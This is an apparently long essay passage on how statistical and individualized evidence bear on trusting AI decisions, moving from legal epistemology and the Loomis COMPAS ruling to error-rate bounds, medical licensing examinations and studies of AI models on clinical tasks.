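Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, would say that the approval has no causal connection to her facts. In Thomson's example, a weaving taxi runs a driver off the road at night. Red Cab operates six of every ten taxis in town and Green Cab the rest, but Red Cab's share explains nothing about this accident. A witness who saw a red taxi would supply the missing connection, because the taxi's color would explain what the witness saw. So would a party for Red Cab's drivers that turned into a drunken brawl that evening, because it would explain the driving.

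Thomson accepts some statistics as individualized evidence. For example, if an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial make-up from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both that difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant. She thinks such a connection between the statistics and the particular case matters because without it a correct belief is just luck. Someone who knows that a friend holds five of the hundred tickets in a lottery can be 95 percent sure that the friend will lose, but does not know it.

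Enoch and his co-authors call a belief *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. They compare a witness who is right about 70 percent of the time with evidence that the Blue Bus Company owns 70 percent of the buses. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still have owned 70 percent of the buses. The program that approves everything also fails this test, since it would have approved the request whatever the patient wrote.

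Smith has two good counterexamples to the sensitivity test. In one, looters carry 99 televisions out of a shop during a riot, while one customer pays for his. The police catch Joe with a television and know nothing else about him. If Joe is an opportunist who would have gone home without a television had he not stolen one, the evidence against him is sensitive, because it would not have existed had he been innocent. Convicting him on it would still be wrong. In the other, a witness truthfully says that she saw a Blue Bus, but a grudge would have made her say so even if she had not seen one. Her evidence is insensitive, yet a court that does not know about the grudge does nothing wrong by relying on it. Smith adds that a court cannot tell whether the evidence against Joe is sensitive without first taking a view on whether he is guilty.

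That last objection is weaker against an AI system. Nobody can rerun the riot with an innocent Joe, but an examiner can give the system the same file with one fact changed, as in a paired-case test. This shows only whether the answer depends on the file, so if the clinic recorded the wrong dates, even a perfectly sensitive system will give an answer based on them.

Smith's own proposal is that evidence gives *normic support* to a claim if, given the evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If a witness names the wrong bus company, something must explain the error, such as a lie, a hallucination or a misleading logo. But if one company owns 90 percent of the buses and the bus turns out to belong to another, no explanation is needed. A court can apply this standard without first deciding who is guilty.

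Smith requires both normic support and a high probability, because evidence can provide normic support for a claim without making it highly probable. For example, an eyewitness can go wrong in so many ways that some mistake may be fairly likely, even though any particular mistake would have an explanation. If the police search a database and find a DNA match with someone who has no other known link to the crime, the match lacks normic support, because another person could share the profile by chance, however unlikely that is. Smith leaves open whether this counts against convictions based on such matches or against his standard.

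Language models also pose a problem for his account. If a model misses the pregnancy because the web form cut off the last line, the error has an explanation. But a model that catches the pregnancy in 99 runs out of 100 may miss it in the remaining run purely by chance. The patient who gets that run is in the same position as the one honest customer in the looted shop.

### The case for counting errors

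These theories could all be right about knowledge and still be bad guides for a court, as Enoch and his co-authors, who proposed the sensitivity account, acknowledge. They ask readers to choose a criminal justice system for their own children. System A convicts only when its courts know that the accused is guilty. System B has less respectable grounds for its verdicts but convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing A would be a kind of fetishism about knowledge. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* returns to this charge. *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (Ross 2019) also defends statistical evidence against critics who take their standards from individual inquiry.

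In Cohen's rodeo example, ordering everyone to pay produces 499 wrong verdicts and ordering nobody to pay produces 501, so counting errors gives little reason to prefer either. If only ten people had bought tickets, the totals would be 10 and 990, and accuracy would be a serious argument for ordering everyone to pay. But all ten wrong verdicts would be against the people who had bought tickets.

Enoch and colleagues instead give a practical reason for caution about statistical evidence. John is outside the stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket. If 98 percent of the crowd are gatecrashers and the court relies on that figure, he will lose his case whether he buys a ticket or climbs the fence. A rule adopted to reduce wrong verdicts would therefore weaken his reason to obey the law. They accept that where such incentives are absent, or other practical considerations outweigh them, courts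 may have no reason to distrust statistics.

A prescription service is probably such a place, since no patient decides whether to become pregnant based on what the renewal software will do. Patients want fewer harmful renewals, and it would be perverse to reject a safer system because its successes did not meet a philosophical standard. But while the parent choosing between A and B does not know what case the child will one day face, the lisinopril patient knows that she is pregnant, so she has no reason to prefer the system with fewer errors overall if it makes more errors with pregnant women.

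### Which group does she belong to?

An error rate always belongs to a group, and one person belongs to many groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* lists this *reference class problem* among the challenges to treating legal proof as a matter of probability, and Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, discusses it as part of the wider puzzle about statistical evidence. Suppose a renewal system has handled 10,000 requests, with these invented results:

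| Group | Requests | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| Women under 45 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Pregnant women | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| Pregnant women who said so in the first line | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Pregnant women who said so near the end | 15 | 14 | 93% |

If the patient is under 45, she belongs to four of these five groups, and the company could truthfully advertise the 0.5 percent. The relevant row for her is the last one, because she mentioned her pregnancy near the end.

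Narrower groups are more relevant but contain fewer cases, and one error in ten cases is compatible with a true rate below 1 percent or above 40 percent. If an examiner keeps adding details (nine weeks pregnant, a 90-day supply, this dose, this pharmacy), the group eventually contains only that patient, leaving no earlier record to consult. It is sensible to stop adding details after the material facts. Dividing patients by pharmacy shrinks every group with no benefit, unless the pharmacy changes what the system receives. An examiner may also have to divide patients by facts that can cause the system to make errors, such as where in the message the pregnancy is mentioned.

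The same problem applies to people. Ross points out that a court could also judge an eyewitness against a group of similar witnesses, and a doctor with a 1 percent error rate may be much worse with pregnant patients. Enoch and his co-authors make the same point about their 70-percent witness, though they set the problem aside. But a doctor can at least answer questions about why she thinks this patient's case is ordinary.

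### A risk score in a Wisconsin sentence

The choice of group had consequences for Eric Loomis. Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge's background report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three scales. The judge refused probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and imposed consecutive sentences of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

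In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the use of his COMPAS scores had denied him an individualized sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted much of his description of the tool. COMPAS compares a defendant with a group of people in its data and, according to its own guide, does not predict what an individual will do. Someone who is young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and a record of failing supervision, will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never committed a violent offence. The state's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases because of circumstances the tool does not consider.

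Nobody had shown the trial judge that the comparison group suited Loomis either. A defence expert testified that the court did not know whether the group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. COMPAS used a national sample, and Wisconsin had not yet checked the tool's accuracy on the state's own population. Loomis also objected to its use of gender. The state replied that COMPAS compared men with men and women with women. The justices thought that ignoring gender would misclassify both, which made this a ruling about reference classes, although the opinion does not use the term.

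The court allowed the scores, with restrictions. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn, among other things, that:

- the company keeps its weighting of the factors secret;
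- the scores identify high-risk groups and cannot single out a high-risk individual;
- some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin.

These warnings are accurate but hard to use. A judge who reads that a score describes groups still has to decide how far to discount it for this defendant, and the warnings include no method for that. The case also did little to test the restrictions, because the trial judge said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court concluded that he had given it "little or no weight".

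The best argument for the ruling is that a judge who ignores the score must also generalise from earlier defendants, using memory and intuition, because nobody has seen what Loomis will do after prison. The court had previously warned judges against trusting conclusions about human nature merely because they feel right. The score also used facts about Loomis, such as his 12 earlier arrests. He could check and correct those facts, but not whether they indicated the same risk for him as for other people.

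COMPAS is an old kind of tool. Lim and Akdemir explain in *Same Words, Different Worlds* (2026) that such tools typically apply a fixed formula to a short list of variables. A language model can read the whole file, so it might notice the circumstances that COMPAS missed. But its average score cannot show whether it does so in a particular case.

### Checking each case or controlling the system

Lim and Akdemir, who teach law at the National University of Singapore, argue that courts in different countries mean different things when they call AI reliable. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia mostly look for individual reliability. When one party there relies on an AI output, the other side challenges it, and the judge may punish a lawyer who failed to check it. By December 2025, courts and tribunals worldwide had reported more than 350 cases involving material that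 AI had made up. In one US divorce case, the trial judge relied on non-existent precedents, and an appeal court reversed the decision.

Chinese judicial policy aims for reliability across many cases. Under the "Smart Court" programme, the state builds AI tools into the courts' work. One function suggests similar past cases to the judge, and another recommends sentencing ranges so that different courts treat similar defendants alike. Officials choose the training material in advance, partly on political grounds, and may leave out controversial judgments. Reliability in this sense therefore includes agreement with the state's interpretation of the law. The two scholars observe that a sentence can be correct by the system's standards and arguably still be unsuitable for the defendant.

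Lim and Akdemir note exceptions to this contrast. Common law countries also issue guidance for whole court systems, such as the Victorian Law Reform Commission's 2025 report on AI. Chinese judges still have to apply the law to the facts of each case, and researchers know little about how far those judges follow the software's recommendations and how far they only appear to. The comparison is mainly between official designs, which may differ from what happens in courtrooms.

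Each approach misses errors that the other might catch. An opponent can expose an invented precedent in minutes, but only if there is one with the time and money to look. Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, has called the growing burden on judges of filtering AI-generated arguments unsustainable. Central control can fix a fault in every court at once, but it can also spread one, and a consistency check won't detect a mistake that every court makes about the same unusual defendant. A system's record also contains no information about how it handles cases missing from the official database.

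### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system's true error rate is *p* and an examiner tests it on *n* independent cases drawn at random. The chance that it gets one case right is 1 − *p*, so the chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the true error rate were 5 percent, the chance of getting 59 cases right in a row would be 0.95^59, or about 4.8 percent.

A test of 59 cases without an error supports an error rate below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence. A system with a rate of 5 percent or more would pass such a test less than one time in twenty, but this does not mean that there is a 95 percent chance that this system is good. At the same confidence level, the number of error-free cases needed to support a rate below *p* is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, which comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 for *n*. Supporting a rate below 1 percent takes 299 error-free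 cases, and a rate below 0.1 percent takes 2,995. An examiner who finds one error needs 93 cases instead of 59 to support a rate below 5 percent.

By this measure, if Utah's physicians reviewed one renewal for each of the first 250 patients and found no errors, they could conclude that the error rate was below about 1.2 percent. That would be a respectable result for the average patient.

Suppose that one request in 200 comes from a pregnant patient, and that the system wrongly renews lisinopril for every one of them while handling everyone else perfectly. Its overall error rate is 0.5 percent. A test of 299 cases has a 22 percent chance of including no pregnant patients, in which case the system would pass. The examiner would then correctly report an overall error rate below 1 percent, even though the rate for pregnant patients like the woman in the example is 100 percent.

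Many people who take blood-pressure drugs are past childbearing age, so pregnancy might be much rarer than that. The last two columns give the chance that a random test contains no pregnant patients at all, for two assumed frequencies:

| Clean cases | Error rate supported | None, if 1 request in 200 | None, if 1 request in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | below 5% | 74% | 99% |
| 299 | below 1% | 22% | 94% |
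| 2,995 | below 0.1% | almost 0% | 55% |

Even after almost 3,000 cases without a failure, the examiner may have learned nothing about pregnancy. In a bound for pregnant patients, *n* counts only the pregnant patients in the test. If there were none, (1 − *p*)^0 equals 1 whatever *p* is, so the result fits a system that always fails pregnant patients as well as it fits one that never does. Three pregnant patients, all handled correctly, would support only the claim that the failure rate for such patients is below 63 percent.

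The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and that the examiner recognises errors. Fifty-nine lightly reworded copies of one request are not 59 independent cases. If a tired physician overlooks the same line as the software, they will record the wrong renewal as correct.

If one request in 200 comes from a pregnant patient, a random sample would need about 11,800 requests to include 59 such patients. If the rate is one in 5,000, it would need about 295,000. Collecting old requests from pregnant patients or writing new ones takes much less work. New requests need to be written with care, because a doctor writing them may state the pregnancy more plainly than a patient would.

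No examiner can test enough cases for every kind of patient. Testing diabetics and aliskiren users separately, for instance, would miss diabetics who take aliskiren. Twenty yes-or-no facts produce more than a million combinations, and 59 cases without an error for each would require about 62 million patients. The examiner has to choose the few combinations where an error would do the most harm. For the rest, the examiner needs evidence other than a count of correct answers to show that the system responds to the facts of the case.

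## What do medical examinations show about a doctor, and about a machine?

Medical examinations also cannot cover every kind of patient. A doctor may treat tens of thousands of people over a career, while an examination may include a few hundred written questions or one or two dozen consultations with actors. Examiners therefore treat a candidate's performance as evidence of a wider ability. AI systems now take the same written examinations and often get very high marks, but it is less clear what those marks are evidence of.

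### How the main formats work

In a *multiple-choice licensing paper*, the candidate reads a paragraph about a patient and chooses the best diagnosis or next step from a short list. The lisinopril request would make an easy question, where the right answer is to stop the drug and replace it. Such a paper covers a lot of medicine in a day and costs little to mark. But the question writer has already done part of the doctor's job by gathering the facts and leaving out most of the irrelevant ones, so a candidate who sees a pregnancy mentioned knows that it is probably relevant.

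An *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE) is a circuit of short stations, at many of which the candidate interviews an actor who has learned a patient's history while an examiner fills in a checklist. Every candidate meets the same patients. An OSCE can test whether a doctor looks for a fact that nobody volunteered. For example, the examiners can tell the actor playing the lisinopril patient to mention her pregnancy only if the candidate asks.

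A *script concordance test* gives the candidate an uncertain situation, a proposed diagnosis or treatment, and then one new finding. The candidate rates how the finding changes the proposal, usually on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely". Suppose a man taking lisinopril has a dry cough, a common side effect of the drug, and the proposed explanation is that the drug caused it. The new finding is that his cough began two years before he started taking lisinopril.

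The questions have no official answers. A panel of experienced doctors takes the test, and candidates earn credit for each answer according to how many panel members chose it. If six of ten panel members choose "much less likely", three "somewhat less likely" and one "no change", the usual scoring gives those answers 1 point, half a point and a sixth of a point.

Of the three formats, this one comes closest to testing whether a candidate knows which facts are material. For an immaterial finding, the best answer is "no change". But the panel defines what is correct, so a candidate who notices something the panel missed loses marks for it. Panels are also expensive to assemble. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* describes an attempt to replace them, in which six language models acted as the experts for a 32-question test that ChatGPT-4o had written for 25 medical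 students. That might be good enough for practice questions, but a board that examined an AI system against a panel of AI systems would mainly learn how much they agree.

### Why one good case proves little

Before the 1970s, researchers mostly looked for a general problem-solving skill that good doctors would bring to any patient. Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka reported in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978) that the same doctor's performance varied widely from case to case. They concluded that solving a clinical problem depends heavily on knowledge of the particular subject. The finding that doing well on one case predicts little about the next is called *case specificity*.

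Even a doctor's communication seems to vary from case to case. *Assessing clinical communication skills in physicians* describes a seven-station OSCE in which scores were consistent within each station, but half of the variation came from particular students doing well or badly with particular cases. *An objective structured clinical exam to measure intrinsic CanMEDS roles* tested 63 doctors in specialist training and also found that communication scores at one station correlated poorly with those at another.

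The remedy is to use more cases, and a standard formula estimates how many. Let *r* be the correlation, across candidates, between scores on any two cases. The *reliability* *R* of an examination with *k* cases is the correlation to expect between candidates' totals and their totals on another *k* cases of the same kind. If each case score has a variance of 1, a total over *k* cases has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. Two totals from different sets of cases have a covariance of *k*²*r*. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

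*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Examiners often want a reliability of at least 0.8 for a decision as serious as granting a licence. If *r* is 0.2, they need 16 cases, because (16 × 0.2) / (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 0.8. If *r* is 0.1, they need 36, because (36 × 0.1) / (1 + 35 × 0.1) = 0.8. At ten minutes a case, 16 cases take two hours and forty minutes, and 36 take six hours. An OSCE with five cases and an *r* of 0.2 has a reliability of about 0.56, so a second sitting with new patients could easily rank the candidates differently.

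Researchers still disagree about what causes the unevenness. In *How specific is case specificity?* (2006), Norman, Bordage and colleagues analysed three Canadian examinations taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. About 80 percent of the error variance came from uneven performance on different questions about the same case, and little came from differences between cases. For example, a student might diagnose a patient correctly but choose the wrong treatment. Two or three questions per case made the best use of examination time. For the lisinopril patient, an examiner could ask separately whether the system held the renewal, how quickly it got her to a clinician, and what it told her to do in the meantime.

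In *Case Specificity*, Kreiter and Bergus ask whether the variation in a doctor's performance from case to case is partly an artefact of measurement. Clinical skill can't be measured as precisely as length, and imprecise marks would make a doctor look inconsistent even if her skill were steady. If they are right, better marking would reduce the number of cases an examination needs, but a board would still be unwise to license anyone after only one consultation.

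The formula does not apply directly to machines, because *r* describes how candidates differ from one another. If five AI systems all got the same questions right and the same questions wrong, there would be no differences to correlate, even if each system's score were perfectly repeatable. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found a similar pattern, in which models from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions. An examiner assessing a single system has to count its errors over many cases instead. The examiner can run a system on 3,000 cases overnight, which is more than a doctor could sit through.

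### Near-perfect papers

The leading models of 2025 scored close to the maximum on written medical examinations. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports their results on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examinations of 2019 and 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97.2 percent, GPT-5 96.3 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1 percent and Grok-4 95.6 percent, with no significant difference between any two. A written licensing examination can therefore no longer show which of these models is better, let alone which would notice a pregnancy mentioned at the end of a long message.

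In the genetics comparison, the five models did just as well on new questions written by experts as on published ones. This is some evidence against the suspicion that models do well because they saw the questions in training. But a model can also do well on a question it has never seen by recognising which answer usually goes with that type of description.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to separate recognition from reasoning. They took 100 licensing-style questions from the MedQA collection and replaced each correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice for 68 of them. Six models then answered those 68 questions in their original and altered forms. DeepSeek-R1's score fell least, from 63 correct answers to 57, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell most, from 55 to 29.

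A model that reasons its way to "reassure the patient" should be able to recognise that reassurance is missing from the list, so the drop suggests that the models had relied on a familiar answer being there. But the altered questions may also be harder, because a candidate has to reject every listed option instead of finding one that fits, and anyone who has practised on ordinary papers has learned to settle for the least bad option. No doctors took the altered version. If they too had lost 15 points, DeepSeek-R1's loss of 9 would look rather good. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost least, so these results may not describe later models well.

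### When a finding should change nothing

Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and his colleagues gave models a harder kind of exam. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 script concordance questions from ten medical datasets, nine of them previously unreleased. They compared the models' results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians, the senior doctors who supervise residents.

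The published version (2025) covered ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 came first with 67.8 percent, followed by GPT-4o with 63.9 percent. A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest score on the Japanese papers, scored 52.1 percent. The models matched or beat students on several of the tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians. This comparison with the human groups is more informative than the percentages, which are not directly comparable because experts disagree with one another on script concordance questions and so do not score 100 percent either.

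About 30 percent of the questions contained a red herring, a finding that should not have changed the diagnosis. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that human clinicians recognised and ignored these findings, while the models treated them as significant about 90 percent of the time. McCoy told the newspaper that the more powerful reasoning models were especially bad at ignoring red herrings.

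Style may explain part of the low score. The reasoning models overused the ends of the scale, and a model that answers "much more likely" where most of the panel chose "somewhat more likely" loses marks despite getting the direction right. Style can't explain the errors on the red herrings, where any answer other than "no change" was wrong. The format may also have made the models do worse, because asking what difference a new finding makes suggests that it makes some, and doctors may be better at resisting that suggestion. A renewal message would not label the pregnancy as a new finding.

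In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) used real intensive-care records and asked a range of models to estimate a risk again each time new information about a patient came in. When seeing an earlier judgment changed a model's estimate, the estimate more often got worse than better. The models reacted more strongly to signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to equally strong signs that it was improving. When the researchers raised the earlier risk estimate from 10 to 90 percent without changing the current evidence, the models' new estimates rose by 26.2 percentage points.

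Some influence from an earlier estimate is reasonable. A doctor taking over a shift would be foolish to ignore a colleague who had put the risk at 90 percent. But here the influence usually did harm, and instructions in the prompt did not fix it. A system with this fault could pass a test that presents each patient once, with complete, current information, and still go wrong on the third day of a hospital stay.

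### Talking to actors and to patients

The best-known OSCE results for an AI system come from Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a language model that interviews patients by text. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians in 159 scenarios. Actors played the patients and consulted both AMIE and one of the physicians in each scenario. Specialist physicians rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors preferred it on 25 of 26. The primary care physicians also had to use text chat, which few of them normally do, so the results are strong evidence about text consultations but weaker evidence that AMIE would outperform the same doctors in a consulting room.

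An actor has learned the facts of the case and can state them clearly when asked. Ordinary users are less able to do this. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the United Kingdom to work through medical scenarios with one of three language models or with their usual source. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home, 56.3 percent of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2 percent of the time.

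The models evidently contained the knowledge, but it often did not reach users, because they left out details the model needed or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The researchers also found that neither standard medical question sets nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures. So a high score on a complete vignette is a poor guide to how the lisinopril patient will fare if she has to decide what to mention. The models in the trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) were general chatbots from 2024 that mostly responded to what users told them. AMIE's designers built it to identify missing information and ask for it, so it might avoid some of these failures.

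Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE on real patients at a Boston clinic. One hundred adults with urgent but not emergency complaints chatted with it up to five days before a doctor's appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed at risk, but none had to. Eight weeks after the appointment, a panel of doctors read each patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis. For the 98 patients who saw a doctor, AMIE's first choice matched that diagnosis in 55 cases, and its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis or something very close to it in 88.

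Eight physicians, who did not know which plans came from AMIE, rated its lists of diagnoses and its treatment plans about as good overall as those of the clinic's doctors, though the doctors' plans were more practical and cheaper. The clinic had sent the doctors AMIE's conversation and its list of diagnoses before the appointment, which may have influenced their own answers. The doctors could also examine the patient, which AMIE could not do. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which sometimes rested on the judgment of a doctor who might have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those 52 cases.

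The woman in the lisinopril example could not have taken part, because the study excluded patients with a known pregnancy. One volunteer had to leave when a pregnancy-related issue came up during the chat. Another left because their real concern was mental health, which the study also excluded. In both cases, the clinic's records gave a different reason for the visit from the one the patient wanted to discuss. That is a good argument for an AI system that asks patients why they have come. It also shows how easily a study can exclude the patients whose particular circumstances make their cases difficult. Patients also had to be comfortable in English and have a computer, and they were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. Halfway through, the team replaced the underlying model with a faster one, so the 100 conversations do not all test the same system.

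AI systems have also done well with real hospital records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched or outperformed doctors in several experiments, some using actual emergency cases. In one case, the model correctly identified a patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, as the likely explanation for the illness. Its answer rightly depended on a detail of that patient's history. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the model had produced second opinions, and had not made decisions in real time or managed anyone's care. It also relied on other people to talk to the patients and record what they said.

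The results also depend on how examiners mark a list of possible diagnoses. Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, reported in April 2026 that 21 models were good at naming the final diagnosis but failed more than 80 percent of the time when they had to list the range of possible ones. AMIE's result of 88 out of 98 came from an easier standard, which required only that the right diagnosis or a near match appear somewhere in the list.

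### Does an examination for people work on machines?

Examiners need only a few questions because they know what mistakes people tend to make. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) base a formal argument against giving machines the same tests on this observation.

An *interpretation* is a way of answering every question one could ask about a concept, and exactly one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People who misunderstand the concept hold one of a fairly small set of other interpretations. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that no person who misunderstands the concept would answer entirely correctly. A person who passes the keystone must therefore hold *f*\*, so the examiner can skip the remaining questions.

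Suppose the concept is which drugs a pregnant patient should stop, and that doctors misunderstand it in only three ways:

| Interpretation | Lisinopril | Enalapril | Folic acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (*f*\*) | stop | stop | continue |
| Stops every drug | stop | stop | stop |
| Stops no drug | continue | continue | continue |
| Has memorised a warning about lisinopril only | stop | continue | continue |
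| Not a mistake doctors make | continue | stop | continue |

The questions about enalapril and folic acid form a keystone for doctors, since a doctor with any of the three human misunderstandings would get at least one of them wrong. But a machine might have the interpretation in the last row, in which case it would answer both correctly and then renew lisinopril for a pregnant woman. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that a keystone for people is a valid test for language models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people can.

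That condition is stronger than necessary. The test would also work if models made strange mistakes, provided that every strange mistake showed up on the keystone. In the table, adding the lisinopril question solves the problem. So the argument shows that examiners need to know how machines fail, not that examinations for machines are impossible. Examiners have generations of people's wrong answers to learn from, but very little evidence about a model that came out last month, and its successor may fail differently.

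To find out whether potemkins exist, the researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used a correct definition as the keystone, which the models gave 94.2 percent of the time. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40 percent of the time at writing an example to specification and 40 percent of the time at editing one. Their error rate at recognising examples was 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing, or about 27 percent wrong answers. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme.

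One objection is that a definition is a poor keystone, since many students can recite one without being able to use it, and no medical board would license a doctor just for defining hypertension. Mancoridis and colleagues simulated tougher keystones that also required several correct uses of the concept, and found that the models did only modestly better on ten further questions. To address the concern that people might fail the tasks too, they gave examples of mistakes that someone who understood the concept would not make. Some of these examples are convincing, but the researchers did not give the tasks to people who could define the concepts, so nobody can say how much of the 40 percent is peculiar to machines.

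The researchers' second method needed no human markers. A model that had answered a question correctly wrote related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers. The models' grades disagreed with the expected ones about 31 percent of the time, or 0.62 on the paper's scale. This method is harsh because it treats any slip as a misunderstanding. A professor who wrote and marked five quiz questions in a hurry would make a few slips too. The models are also old by now, and some of the newer ones in the study did well on a related test of whether a model recognises its own examples as examples. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 on that test, close to perfect, against 0.64 for GPT-4o. But o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o on the self-grading test.

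The medical evidence gives better reason to think machines fail in unfamiliar ways. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten doctors and five older models whether patients could look after themselves, should see a clinician or needed tests. On the original descriptions, GPT-4o agreed with the majority of doctors 91.7 percent of the time, slightly more than individual doctors did. When they rewrote the descriptions in more emotional or colloquial language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about 10 points.

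Rewriting a case might accidentally change its medical content, so the researchers also looked separately at cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same. In those cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across all types of rewriting, and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 14.2. Selecting these cases almost guarantees that the doctors look consistent, but it does not explain why the models' scores fell. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, lost only 1.3 points, although it was the least accurate to begin with. An exam written only in tidy clinical prose would have ranked GPT-4o well ahead of MedGemma without showing that rewriting lowered GPT-4o's score more.

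In a smaller example from Boston, AMIE told a patient that the date of an operation was in the future when the operation had already taken place, and the supervising physician had to correct the error. Licensing examinations don't check whether a doctor can tell past dates from future ones, because anyone who couldn't would not get through medical school. Examinations designed for people sensibly leave out many such abilities, but an AI system can fail at any of them.

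Mancoridis and colleagues accept one weaker use of examinations. If a system gets 95 percent of a random sample of questions right, it should get about 95 percent of other questions from the same source right, however oddly it reaches its answers. For a renewal service, the useful source is renewal messages, including long and muddled ones from patients who mention a pregnancy last or only when asked. A score on those messages would be better evidence than a score on a licensing exam, even if the exam is harder. It would also be fairer, because patients don't send a list of options, so a system that gets questions wrong when "None of the other answers" is an option might still handle renewals well.

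## What does supervised practice add to an examination?

Medical boards require doctors to practise under supervision as well as pass examinations. In the United States, a medical graduate must work as a supervised *resident*, generally for at least a year to get a full licence and for three years or more to qualify in a specialty. During that time she treats patients no examiner chose, and senior doctors see what she does.

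### How a trainee earns independence

In a mini-clinical evaluation exercise, a supervisor watches a resident with a real patient for perhaps 15 or 20 minutes and then marks her questioning, physical examination and judgment. One session, like one examination station, is weak evidence of her ability, so training programmes collect many sessions with different patients and supervisors.

These observations help supervisors decide how closely to watch her. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed dividing a specialty into *entrustable professional activities*, pieces of work that a programme can hand over separately, which could include renewing long-term prescriptions. A trainee starts by watching, then does the work with a supervisor in the room, then with one nearby who checks afterwards, then alone. Finally, she may supervise others. Supervisors make an *entrustment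 decision* each time they move her up a step. A trainee may renew prescriptions alone long before they let her put in a chest drain unsupervised.

Supervisors also consider whether a resident knows when to call for help and admits what she has not checked. A resident who never calls is more worrying than one who calls for roughly one patient in four, even if the second is slow.

Boards use similar methods with licensed clinicians who have been disciplined. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe a clinician on probation whose supervisor explained how he reviewed her charts and when she could reach him. He reported that she was doing well and that she contacted him whenever she had concerns, and the board moved her to quarterly check-ins.

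### What real patients expose

An exam question usually states all the relevant facts. Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone on Utah's list of renewable drugs, requires periodic blood tests, but a patient whose last test was three years ago may still answer every question truthfully. At the same May meeting, the board's chair, Alan Smith, warned that patients may leave out part of their medical history, intentionally or not, and that an AI system's interpretation can only be as good as the information it has. Doctors have the same problem, but they can often check the chart or phone the clinic.

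Real patients also raise problems that nobody asked about. A man who wants more blood-pressure tablets may mention that he gets dizzy on the stairs, and the resident has to decide whether that changes the renewal. Unlike an exam, which ends when the candidate answers, practice may also let her see him again six weeks later and learn that the drug raised his potassium.

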